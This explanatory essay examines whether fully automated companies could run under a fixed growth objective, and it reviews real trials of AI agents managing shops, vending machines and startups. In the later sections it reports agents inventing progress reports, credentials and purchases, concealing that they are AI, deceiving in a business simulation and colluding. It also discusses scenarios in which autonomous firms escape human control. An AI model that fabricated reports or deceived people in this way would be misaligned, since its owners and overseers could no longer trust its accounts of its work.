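# Companies with no human labour, and whether growth could replace human goal-setting

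## What a fully automated company is, and the case for giving it a fixed goal

A fully automated company is one in which people do none of the work or management, though they may still own it. Machines make the product. A software manager, an AI system that makes the operating decisions, sets prices, buys materials and chooses what to build next. Economists, AI safety researchers and essayists have written about such companies, mostly to ask whether software could run one and how that would affect everyone else.

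Once nobody works at a company or manages it, the one job left for people seems to be deciding what the company is for. Perhaps a fixed instruction to grow and make copies of itself could replace that job too. Several of the claims behind this strange-sounding proposal have serious support, and judging it requires a careful look at what people in companies do now.

### What people do in a company

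At a company that makes batteries for electric cars, the most visible thing people do is labour. They mix chemicals, run the assembly line, write code, drive forklifts and answer angry customers. A scientist who designs a better cell is also doing labour, though it is skilled.

Managers, the layer above, decide what to charge, which supplier to use, who to hire and what to do when a shipment of lithium arrives late. They take the company's aim as given and look for ways to reach it.

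Somebody also has to allocate capital, which means deciding where the money goes. Inside the company, leaders choose between a second factory, a research laboratory and a payment to shareholders. Outside it, banks, funds and individual investors decide whether to finance the battery maker or, say, a shipping line. Software already does some of this work. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, cited figures from the mid-2010s that attributed between half and two thirds of share trading in the United States to automated systems. That probably overstates how much of capital allocation software had taken over, because trading a share for a fraction of a second is very different from choosing which industries to finance for twenty years.

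Goal-setting, the fourth layer, means deciding what the company should aim at and when that aim should change. It is easy to overlook because it may take only one afternoon in ten years. A founder who turns down a generous takeover offer because the buyer would close the laboratory is setting a goal, and so are shareholders who vote to wind up the company. Switching from car batteries to truck batteries because they are more profitable doesn't count, since the company's aim is still to make money.

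People who imagine automating a company tend to stop at this fourth layer. Monti, in *The future I imagine*, a personal blog post, describes a "fully autonomous company" in which software runs endless experiments on every function that has a measurable target, while people still set objectives, define the metrics and exercise judgment. Haldar, in *The Automatic Corporation*, goes further and treats a company as a feedback loop that proposes products, puts them on the market, learns from the results and adjusts to maximise some "value function, typically profit". He sees no reason why software couldn't run the whole loop. The chief executive would become a kind of maintenance engineer who fixes bugs, tunes parameters and eventually leaves the system to run itself. But Haldar doesn't give the software the choice of value function, which someone makes before the loop starts.

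An example in the legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) comes closer to a fully automated company. Software produces and distributes a newsletter, and the owner earns a profit without dealing with any customers. The paper argues that when software handles all of production and distribution, people can also hand over their discretion to it. Discretion over how to serve subscribers is narrower than discretion over what the business is for, but an owner who never looks at the business may in practice give up both.

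### Owners, agents and scores

The owners of a company, whom economists call residual claimants, are whoever is entitled to what remains after it has paid its debts and costs. Workers get wages and lenders get interest whether the year was good or bad, but the owners may get nothing. The owners also usually hold the final vote. In a large company they are too numerous and too busy to run it themselves, so they elect a small board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions.

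This arrangement creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. When you (the principal) cannot see everything that someone acting for you (the agent) does, it is hard to get them to pursue your aims. A chief executive who enjoys running a big company may buy competitors at prices that leave the shareholders poorer, and the shareholders may not find out for years. The same problem arises between the chief executive and a sales manager, and between the sales manager and the sales staff.

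In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose managers are all copies of one AI chief executive. He argues that the agency problem inside the company would disappear, because the copies would not work against one another. But it would get worse between the AI chief executive and the shareholders, because the chief executive would know everything that happens in the company and the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. The shareholders' problem doesn't depend on the more exotic parts of that picture, though, because it would arise with any software manager that takes in far more information than its owners can read.

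One response is to leave the agent no room for interpretation by writing its aim as an objective function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The software estimates the average score each action would bring, weighted by how likely each result is, and takes the action with the highest average. Because the rule scores every outcome, it also ranks outcomes that differ in ways its author never thought about. If the score is annual profit in dollars, a year with a profit of $10 million and a poisoned river ranks above a year with $9 million and a clean one, unless somebody also included the river in the rule.

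An objective function that leaves out the river is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but only partly matches it. Companies already run on proxies. Shareholders may want a comfortable old age in a pleasant town, but they judge the chief executive by the share price. If the town becomes unpleasant, they can notice and change their instructions. Handing goal-setting to a fixed rule removes this chance to correct the goal, so the choice of rule matters a good deal.

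### Profit, market value, growth and replication

Profit is what a company earns over a period after subtracting its costs. Market value is what investors would pay today for the whole company. It depends on all the profit they expect the company to make in the future and on what they could earn by investing elsewhere. Growth is a rise in some stated quantity, usually revenue, assets or productive capacity. Replication means creating more companies or plants that work like the original and have the same objective.

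These often rise together, which is presumably why people treat them as the same, but maximising one can require the opposite decision from maximising another. Suppose the battery company earns $10 million a year, investors expect that to continue indefinitely, and they could earn 8% on similar investments elsewhere. The business is worth $10 million divided by 0.08, or $125 million. It also has $10 million in cash, which its software manager could spend on a new plant that would add $200,000 a year to profit. The plant would increase assets in use, productive capacity and annual profit, and the company would be worth $10.2 million divided by 0.08, or $127.5 million. If the manager paid the cash to shareholders instead, they would have $10 million and a company worth $125 million, so building the plant would leave them $7.5 million poorer. A manager told to maximise market value would therefore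 pay out the cash, while one told to maximise capacity would build the plant.

"Growth" can refer to an increase in any of several quantities. A company can double its revenue by reselling other firms' batteries at cost, or double its assets by buying a competitor, without anyone building a new factory. A growth objective, meaning an instruction to make a stated quantity rise as fast as possible, is therefore incomplete until someone states the quantity. Growth is also distinct from replication. A company can grow for a century and remain one company, or it can replicate without growing by dividing its plants between two offspring companies.

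Writers differ on which of these an automated company would pursue. Haldar assumes profit. Jerry Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, warns of "algorithmic corporations" that put shareholder value first. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), imagines companies whose objective is loosely "maximizing production" within their industries, although the real objective lies in a large network of numbers that nobody can read. Pueyo, an ecologist, describes firms that maximise their own growth, which he notes is related but not identical to maximising profit. Predictions about profit or share prices therefore don't by themselves support an argument for growth.

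### The battery company

The best-known picture of a company that gets rid of its people is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a thought experiment by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It begins with a maker of electric-car batteries and what each person involved wants from it. The inventor believes that technology can improve human life, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a very large yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car so that she can drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but it also serves many purposes that have nothing to do with profit.

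Now the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many battery designs, keeps the best and varies them again. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each replacement makes sense for a firm trying to maximise shareholder value. Alexander then gives the shares to a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm. Finally, he removes the human customers. No mothers drive to soccer practice any more, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between sites. If this happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which sell to one another. The economy builds mines, railways and factories, and shows every sign of growth that economies show today. Alexander calls it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

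The inventor and the workers did labour, the chief executive managed, and the shareholders allocated capital. But nobody in the story ever replaces the goal-setters or decides that the company should exist for its own expansion. Each replacement serves the existing aim of shareholder value, and that aim remains in force after the people who had reasons for it have gone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar drift in more everyday terms, in which companies never plan to automate fully but make one department more efficient and then another.

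Alexander describes this future without recommending or predicting it. He expects superintelligent AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone has time to build an economy around it. But he thinks a future like the one he describes would follow from the assumptions of the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* prompted the essay: human-level AI is hard to build, no sudden explosion of machine intelligence comes soon, and the economy grows fast. Alexander's version removes the "ems", the software copies of human brains that do the work in Hanson's economy.

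Alexander also doubts two of his own steps. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on, which suggests that every company ought to trace back to some human want unless a closed circuit of firms arises by accident. Ownership seems to trace back to people in the same way. A fund run by an algorithm holds somebody's money, and if another fund owns it, the chain still ought to end with a person. He calls people the stockholders of last resort, then asks in brackets whether this is right.

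Pueyo describes how the chain of ownership leading back to humans could break. Some companies have no effective owners (he mentions nonprofits), and others could own one another in a ring. Neither kind has to pay dividends to anyone outside, so both can put all their earnings into expansion, and Pueyo expects them to outcompete companies that pay households. His scenario assumes that markets face almost no political restraint and that technology is close to its limits, so it gives little indication of how likely such a break is under present law.

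### The argument in five premises

Alexander's company loses its human purposes by accident. Someone might instead propose this outcome deliberately, arguing that a company with a fixed growth objective needs no one to set its goals. The case below is a reconstruction that combines claims various authors make separately, often as warnings, and states each as strongly as is plausible.

1. Software and machines can do all of a company's work and all of its managing.
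2. Production can reproduce its own means: machines can make the machines, and the plants, that further production requires.
3. Growth is a sufficient goal for a company, because it is measurable and because the other commercial aims serve it.
4. Competition would select that goal anyway, whatever goals people preferred.
5. The output needs no human buyers, since automated companies can buy from one another.

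Therefore a company can run, expand and replicate under a fixed growth objective, and no person has to decide what it is for.

Premise 1 is the most familiar, and its defenders usually argue from the limits of human managers. Haldar claims that a company's productivity rises only as the four-fifths power of its headcount, so doubling the staff multiplies output by about 1.74. He suspects that the loss arises because people at the top don't know what happens in day-to-day work, and the people doing that work don't know what the company needs. He conjectures that software that handles both kinds of information might avoid this loss, and might even do better as it grows. Premise 1 doesn't require software to outperform human managers, only to work without them, but it does require software to do "all the work", including the awkward tasks that nobody has thought to automate.

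Premise 2 has a physical requirement and a financial one. The physical requirement is an engineering problem. In Critch's story, some manufacturers can build almost anything with robots once they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. The financial requirement gets less attention. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation generates enough resources to pay for its own further development without drawing on people's savings from wages. It calls this point "breakaway", which refers to a pattern of saving and investment rather than a particular level of technology. A world could have machines that build machines and still depend on human savers to finance them. If the growth objective includes replication, Premise 2 also requires some way for whole companies to copy themselves.

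For premises 4 and 5 the fullest statement is Pueyo's. His starting point is that companies grow mainly out of retained earnings, meaning the part of their earnings that they keep. For all companies together he writes these as

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is what the companies produce from natural resources, labour and capital; wL is the wage bill; iK is what they pay to households that supply capital, as dividends and interest; δK is the wear and tear on equipment; and g is taxes, net of what governments pay back. Companies that retain more grow faster. Over time they make up more of the economy, and the rest shrink or fail, so the economy fills with companies that behave as though growth were their goal. No programmer has to choose it. Critch makes a similar point about competitive pressure: it works like a thermostat, and the result is much the same whether managers or engineers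 lose their jobs first.

Pueyo then works through the terms of the equation. If machines outperform people at everything, wages go to zero. If companies without human owners win, payments to households go to zero as well. Households then have nothing to spend, so nearly all remaining demand comes from companies buying equipment from one another. This is premise 5, which Pueyo derives from premise 4. He adds that this demand "would serve no purpose". He leaves open whether the economy as a whole would grow faster if every company maximised its own growth.

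*The Autofac Era*, an online essay about an economy with highly capable AI tools but no artificial general intelligence, argues against premise 5. It argues that AI tools have no wants, not even a preference for working over being switched off, so people remain the only source of demand, and an automated economy makes sense only while there are people who want things. That seems right about tools that wait for orders. But the essay makes an exception for tools that keep delivering results after everyone who wanted those results has gone. A company with a standing order to grow looks very much like that exception, because the growth objective would supply the want that the tools lack. Whether such companies could keep one another in business is a separate economic question.

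Premise 3 has the least written in its favour, so its case has to be made from scratch. Expansion costs money, so a company that pursues it must control its costs, keep any customers it has, maintain its equipment and avoid the kind of trouble that leads courts to seize assets. A single growth target therefore encourages a good deal of sensible commercial behaviour. Growth is also measurable. Owners who disagree about everything else can agree on whether capacity rose last year, and an auditor can check it, which partly eases the principal-agent problem that Patel expects to get worse. The premise is weakest in its claim that growth is "sufficient". A growth target may be sufficient to direct a software manager, since there is always more growth to pursue, but it may still be far from sufficient as an account of what anybody wants from a company, and these arguments don't address that.

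Premises 3 and 4 are also in slight tension. Under premise 3, growth is a reasonable goal to choose, but premise 4 implies that the choice makes no difference because companies with other goals will disappear. If premise 4 is true, it explains why people might end up with growth-seeking companies, but it gives them no reason to be pleased about it, because the goal that survives competition may not be one anyone would have chosen.

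### Who defends it

Nobody seems to defend all five premises together as a recommendation. Pueyo's scenario contains something close to premises 4 and 5, and he treats it as a reason to change the economic system before it is too late. He rejects the spirit of premise 3 because he thinks it is misleading to assume that growth is good in itself. In Critch's story, the boards of the automated companies can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the story ends in human extinction. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), allow that idealists might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. But they worry that an economy able to sustain and expand itself without people would leave people with nothing to trade and so no influence over it.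 Davis also writes to warn, and thinks governments have the tools to prevent the outcome.

Patel is much more enthusiastic about automated firms, and he expects competition to favour them strongly. But he keeps profit and loss as an outside check, because he thinks a large organisation's internal plans drift away from reality unless customers and markets correct them. So he accepts something like premises 1 and 4, but he doesn't commit to growth as the goal or to an economy without human buyers.

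The British philosopher Nick Land, whom Alexander names as the inspiration for the ascended economy, probably comes nearest to welcoming the conclusion. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that his work had been guided for twenty years by the question of whether capitalism and artificial intelligence are fundamentally heading for the same end. Those remarks are brief and contain no argument about companies. In his blog posts, Land goes further and claims that general-purpose drives, such as gaining resources and becoming more capable, are the only real purposes. Someone who believed that would find premise 3 easy to accept, but it is a claim about purposes in nature generally and does not address the economics of premises 2 and 5.

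### Running, and doing anyone good

If all five premises are true, a company could run, perhaps indefinitely, with no people in it and no people setting its goals. It would not necessarily benefit anyone. A company's money reaches people mainly through wages, payments to the households that own capital, and taxes, and all three have a minus sign in Pueyo's equation. People can also benefit by buying what the company makes, but under premise 5 the company doesn't need them as customers. An automated company could therefore score higher and higher on its growth objective while all of these benefits shrank to nothing.

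People could still have incomes in an economy without human labour. Pueyo reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that in an enormously productive economy, even a tiny share of the output would be a fortune for each person. Alexander imagines governments or charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, which he thinks would be a very good outcome, at least for a while. Pueyo replies to Bostrom that a tiny share of income buys very little if food and land stay scarce and people have to bid for them against companies that want the same resources. Who is right depends on who owns the companies, what governments can still tax, and what happens to the price of necessities. A growth objective doesn't settle any of these, and a company could meet it fully whether people's shares made them rich or bought them very little.

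## What software managers can do today, and what people still do for them

Premise 1 is that software and machines can do all of a company's work and management. It is the easiest of the five premises to test, because anyone with a small business can put an AI system in charge of it and see what happens. Since 2025, people have tried this with office vending machines, a gift shop, cafés, online software businesses and a startup whose staff are almost all software. Some of these businesses lost money through basic mistakes, and one reportedly more than doubled its revenue, but people still did important work in all of them.

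Companies had announced AI chief executives before, but mostly for show. The spirits company Dictador, for example, gave the title to a humanoid robot called Mika. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, Mika was a decision-support tool, and human executives still made the major decisions.

### How an AI-run business is built

An AI-run business starts with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, in which it reads a description of the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A tool might search the web, send an email or change a price. The owner also writes standing instructions, which usually state the aim of the business in a sentence or two.

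Memory is a surprisingly large problem. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and months of orders, complaints and bank balances won't fit. So the agent keeps notes on things like cash and pending deliveries, and looks them up later. If it writes down something false, it will read the same error when it checks its notes.

Larger set-ups divide the work among several agents. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see where they fail, uses a lead agent as a sort of chief executive in its shops and cafés. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that sub-agents under the lead agent handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

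Agents that divide work among themselves can pass a task back and forth, as people in offices do. Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, runs businesses on a network of agents called Steve. During a website update, Steve's growth agent gave the job to its engineering agent, which gave it straight back. This continued because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to finish the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

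The agents also need money, and their owner needs a way to limit how they use it. An owner can give an agent a payment card or require a person to place every order. Skyfall AI describes a middle option, in which a program checks each action before Steve takes it, based on the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers. The program then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger. The owner writes some of these rules, and Steve learns others over time.

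### One order, from request to shelf

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop simple enough to follow one restocking order from start to finish. Working with Andon Labs, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. They named the agent Claudius, and by late 2025 it had a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash.

Suppose an employee asks Claudius for a case of Dutch chocolate milk through Slack, the office messaging service. Claudius has instructions to research a product before it answers, so it uses a web browser to compare suppliers and check delivery times. It then works out a price. Its inventory records show what it paid for each item, which makes selling at a loss less likely, and Seymour Cash has forbidden margins under 50%. Claudius sends the employee a payment link and collects the money before ordering.

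Claudius has to stop at this point because it has no way to pay a supplier. Anthropic set it up this way so that it would always check with a person before buying. After somebody approves the purchase and the milk arrives, a person from Andon Labs puts it in the fridge. Claudius can then set itself a reminder to check the stock.

Software made most of the decisions here, including where to buy the milk and what to charge for it. People carried the goods and could veto any purchase. A veto may take only a few seconds, but it gives people a lot of power over the software running the shop.

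### Project Vend

The shop did worse in its first phase, in early 2025, when Claudius ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had no manager. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the goal. Willison quotes the instruction in *Project Vend*: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful goods. It was much worse at making money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online in the United States, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes, but was offering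 them again within days. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop.

People also did more of the work than Claudius's instructions suggested. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop when Claudius asked for help through its email tool, which couldn't send real emails, and they secretly played the wholesaler too.

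For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added better tools, Seymour Cash, and an agent named Clothius that made custom T-shirts and hats. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. Because Anthropic changed so much at once, it's hard to tell how much the better models helped. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

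Adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. After Seymour arrived, Claudius cut its discounts by about 80% and gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite Seymour. Claudius and Seymour ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that another layer of software can replace a human supervisor.

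Employees kept finding ways to fool the new version. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. The shop still needed human support, partly to get the agents out of these situations.

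Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs had already reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of the agents running its other machines had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly.

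### Vending-Bench

Pranks and giveaways make it hard to tell how good an agent is at business, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which every model faces the same problem. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that suppliers may be hostile, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs sets the goal, which is to finish the year with as much money as possible. It averages each model's score over five runs.

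Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached that figure while competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 for customers on the same street, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the balance of a model running the only machine.

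Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May 2026, did much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports finding none of the deception it had seen in recent Claude models, so it is unclear how much of those models' profit had depended on deception.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 earned. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring a human player's score, and because it built the simulation, it knows better than any player would what works. Even if a good human manager would make only half as much, the models still earned far less.

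In June 2026, Lichtenberg quoted Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that he doesn't think people could run a real vending machine much better than his company's agent does. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate for the simulated machine, although an office fridge may leave less room for clever strategy.

### Andon Labs' shops and cafés

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The company told Luna to make a profit, but its founders are more interested in finding out what Luna can't do.

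Luna had far more freedom than Claudius. It chose the shop's concept, set the prices, picked the stock and hired the staff, as Tom Ryan reported for the trade publication RetailWire. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. In job interviews it didn't always mention that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face.

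Luna's judgment was less impressive. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on *New York Times* reporting, says that Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. An incident record, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

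Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to cover its expenses, which is roughly $15,000 a month, or twice the rent. It also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The loss alone is weak evidence that Luna manages badly, because plenty of shops with human managers also lose money at first, especially on expensive streets. Having to close because nobody is on the rota is stronger evidence.

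In August, Luna decided to fire an employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reported the decision and complained that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. The complaint is partly fair, because Andon Labs gets attention from Luna's mistakes as well as its successes. That attention may make the startup more willing to publish the mistakes, but it also gives the startup little reason to close a shop that loses money.

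The cafés work in much the same way. When one needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers. A café in Sweden passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about companies, reports that the café's agent, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales and accepted a loss on one event for exposure. People still make the coffee, and Petersson admits that cafés and shops are messier than vending machines.

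Agents also struggle when many people want things at once. About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. Then it ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies barely arrived in time.

### Skyfall's theme park and its three businesses

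A software business avoids the coffee-maker problem because its product, customers and payments are all online. Skyfall AI chose one for its trial, after testing language models in a much stranger business.

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier test, a game in which the player runs a simulated theme park on a 20-by-20 grid. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and guests then spend the day in the park. The researchers set the goal, which is to make the park as valuable as possible after 50 days. A harder version lasts 100 days and requires players to invest in research to unlock better rides, shops and staff.

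GPT-5 did best of the language models, but its parks were worth only 8.8% as much as those of expert human players on the easy version and 4.4% as much on the harder one. Many of the mistakes came from poor planning. On the harder version, Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of their turns. Models other than GPT-5 unlocked an expensive roller coaster in 14 games but built it in only one of them.

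The comparison favours people. The human scores came from a public leaderboard, where players could retry the same park as often as they liked and share strategies. The models played from a manual and could see only their last five turns. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say the human score is a ceiling to aim for, not a like-for-like comparison. Most of them also work for Skyfall, which is trying to sell something better than a plain language model, and they tested models from 2025. The result that seems hardest to explain away is that most models did no better or got worse after 100 days of practice. GPT-5 improved on the harder version, but only to 6.5%. Human managers get better partly by running a business, so if a software manager doesn't, someone else will have to do the learning.

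Skyfall designed Steve to fix this. Steve works from what Skyfall calls a world model, a program that estimates how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. Steve can use the model to forecast sales before an advertising campaign. Afterwards, it compares the forecast with what happened and revises the model. Steve can also rewrite its own code and instructions, within limits that the owner sets.

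In July 2026, Gizmodo reported that Skyfall planned to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months. By November 2026, Steve-001 was running three such businesses. Stanciuc, using figures Skyfall supplied, reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. Skyfall says that revenue at this second business had been falling for five years and has now stabilised, with new customers arriving. Steve-001 had been running the third for only a week.

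These figures are hard to interpret, even the more than doubling of revenue. Skyfall measures the increase over the last quarter but says Steve has been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall's press release doesn't include revenue totals, costs or profits. A business with very few customers can double its revenue by finding a few more, and a business of any size can usually raise revenue by spending heavily on advertising. Without a similar business under human management to compare with, nobody can tell how much a new owner with money and enthusiasm would have achieved without Steve. The business that stopped shrinking might be the more impressive case, although it had been declining for five years and the pause has lasted only a couple of months.

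### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup closer to an ordinary office, and filled most of the jobs with agents, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff shared the chief executive job with an agent called Kyle. Other agents ran technology, sales and human resources. Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, to see how a person would respond to a software boss. The company's main goal was to create an app.

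Within three months, in a highly structured environment, the agents helped produce a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a service that wastes time on the internet for its users and emails them a summary. The service has some users, but the company has made no money.

The agents also made things up. Ash, the chief technology officer, reported in detail that mobile performance had risen by 40%, when no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed a degree from Stanford and a seven-figure investment, neither of which existed. Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what the agents told him was false. Their memories made this worse, because an agent went on treating its inventions as facts. An invented progress report is more damaging than an obvious failure, since the owner may plan the next month's work around it.

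Managing people went badly too. Agents gave Julia tasks and forgot about them. Megan, the head of sales and marketing, fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as though she still worked there. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates, and used $30 of computing credit before he stopped them. However, they generally couldn't keep ongoing work moving without his prompting. Ratliff said agents were easier to manage than people in some ways, because they had no feelings or personal lives to consider. But being the only human executive gave him more work, since he had to keep checking what was real.

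### The work that people kept

Vending-Bench and Mini Amusement Parks are simulations, so nobody had to carry boxes or sign a lease. In the real businesses, people did the following.

| Business | Physical work | Accounts and legal set-up | Spending and checking | Choice of aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Andon Labs and office staff stocked the fridges | Andon Labs built the hardware and software | A person checked every purchase in the second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs chose profit |
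| Andon Market | Two employees ran the shop floor | Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained permits and legally employed the staff | Andon Labs set the budget and Luna spent it | Andon Labs chose profit |
| Steve-001's businesses | Little, since the products are digital | Skyfall bought the businesses | The owner approved the most important decisions | Skyfall aimed to double revenue |
| HurumoAI | Little, since the product is an app | Ratliff founded the company | Ratliff checked whether the agents' work was real | Ratliff chose to build an app |

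The table leaves out some less visible work. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Andon Labs' team handles personnel matters at the shop. If Luna cancels a shift, people make sure the worker still gets paid. Skyfall has 25 staff, according to The Logic, and its three businesses depend on any work they do to repair Steve. People may keep some of the work in the legal column even if software becomes able to do it, because the law may require a human signature.

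### No manager, or no labour

Petersson says that Andon Labs' businesses have no human decision-makers, but Lichtenberg points out that they still employ people for physical tasks. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants at Andon Market greeting customers and restocking shelves. Spider's Web compares the shop with Żabka Nano, a Polish chain in which customers shop without meeting any staff. People still order Żabka Nano's stock, study its sales figures and clean its coffee machines. A fully automated company would have to do without both managers, whom Andon Market has largely replaced, and shop assistants, whom Żabka Nano has removed.

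On labour, these trials give premise 1 almost no support. None of the shops or cafés had a robot to unpack boxes or make coffee. When a job was physical, the software asked a person to do it, and Luna's skill at hiring is partly skill at finding people to do what it can't. The online businesses avoid this problem by having little physical work to do, which works for selling apps but not for making batteries.

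The trials provide much more evidence about managing, and it supports a good deal of the premise. Software agents have found suppliers, set prices, bought stock, interviewed applicants, run advertising and issued refunds in real businesses. In early 2025, Claudius couldn't recognise an easy profit on a soft drink. About a year later, an agent from the same family of models was opening a shop. Better procedures explain some of that progress, but they are easy to copy, so this shouldn't reassure sceptics much. The blue blazer incident is also poor evidence that software can't manage a business, because it involved a model that Anthropic replaced long ago.

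The trials haven't shown that software can manage a business for long without anyone watching. The agents can do most of the individual tasks, but the business depends on their doing nearly all of them properly, month after month. Even if a person has to step in on only one decision in fifty, that decision may be the one that keeps the shop open or stops an illegal contract. Human checking also makes the software look better than it is, because errors that people catch never reach the accounts. We would therefore learn more from counting the hours people spend on each business than from another revenue figure.

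Petersson expects the gap to close soon. He estimates that full automation is zero years away for a vending machine business, about two years away for something like Walmart and about five for health care. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and two years seems very short for a retailer with so many shelves to stack. But premise 1 is about what software and machines can do, and it doesn't include a date. The part about management could plausibly come true for small online businesses within a few years, perhaps sooner if owners accept some costly mistakes. The part about labour depends on robotics, which none of these trials tested.

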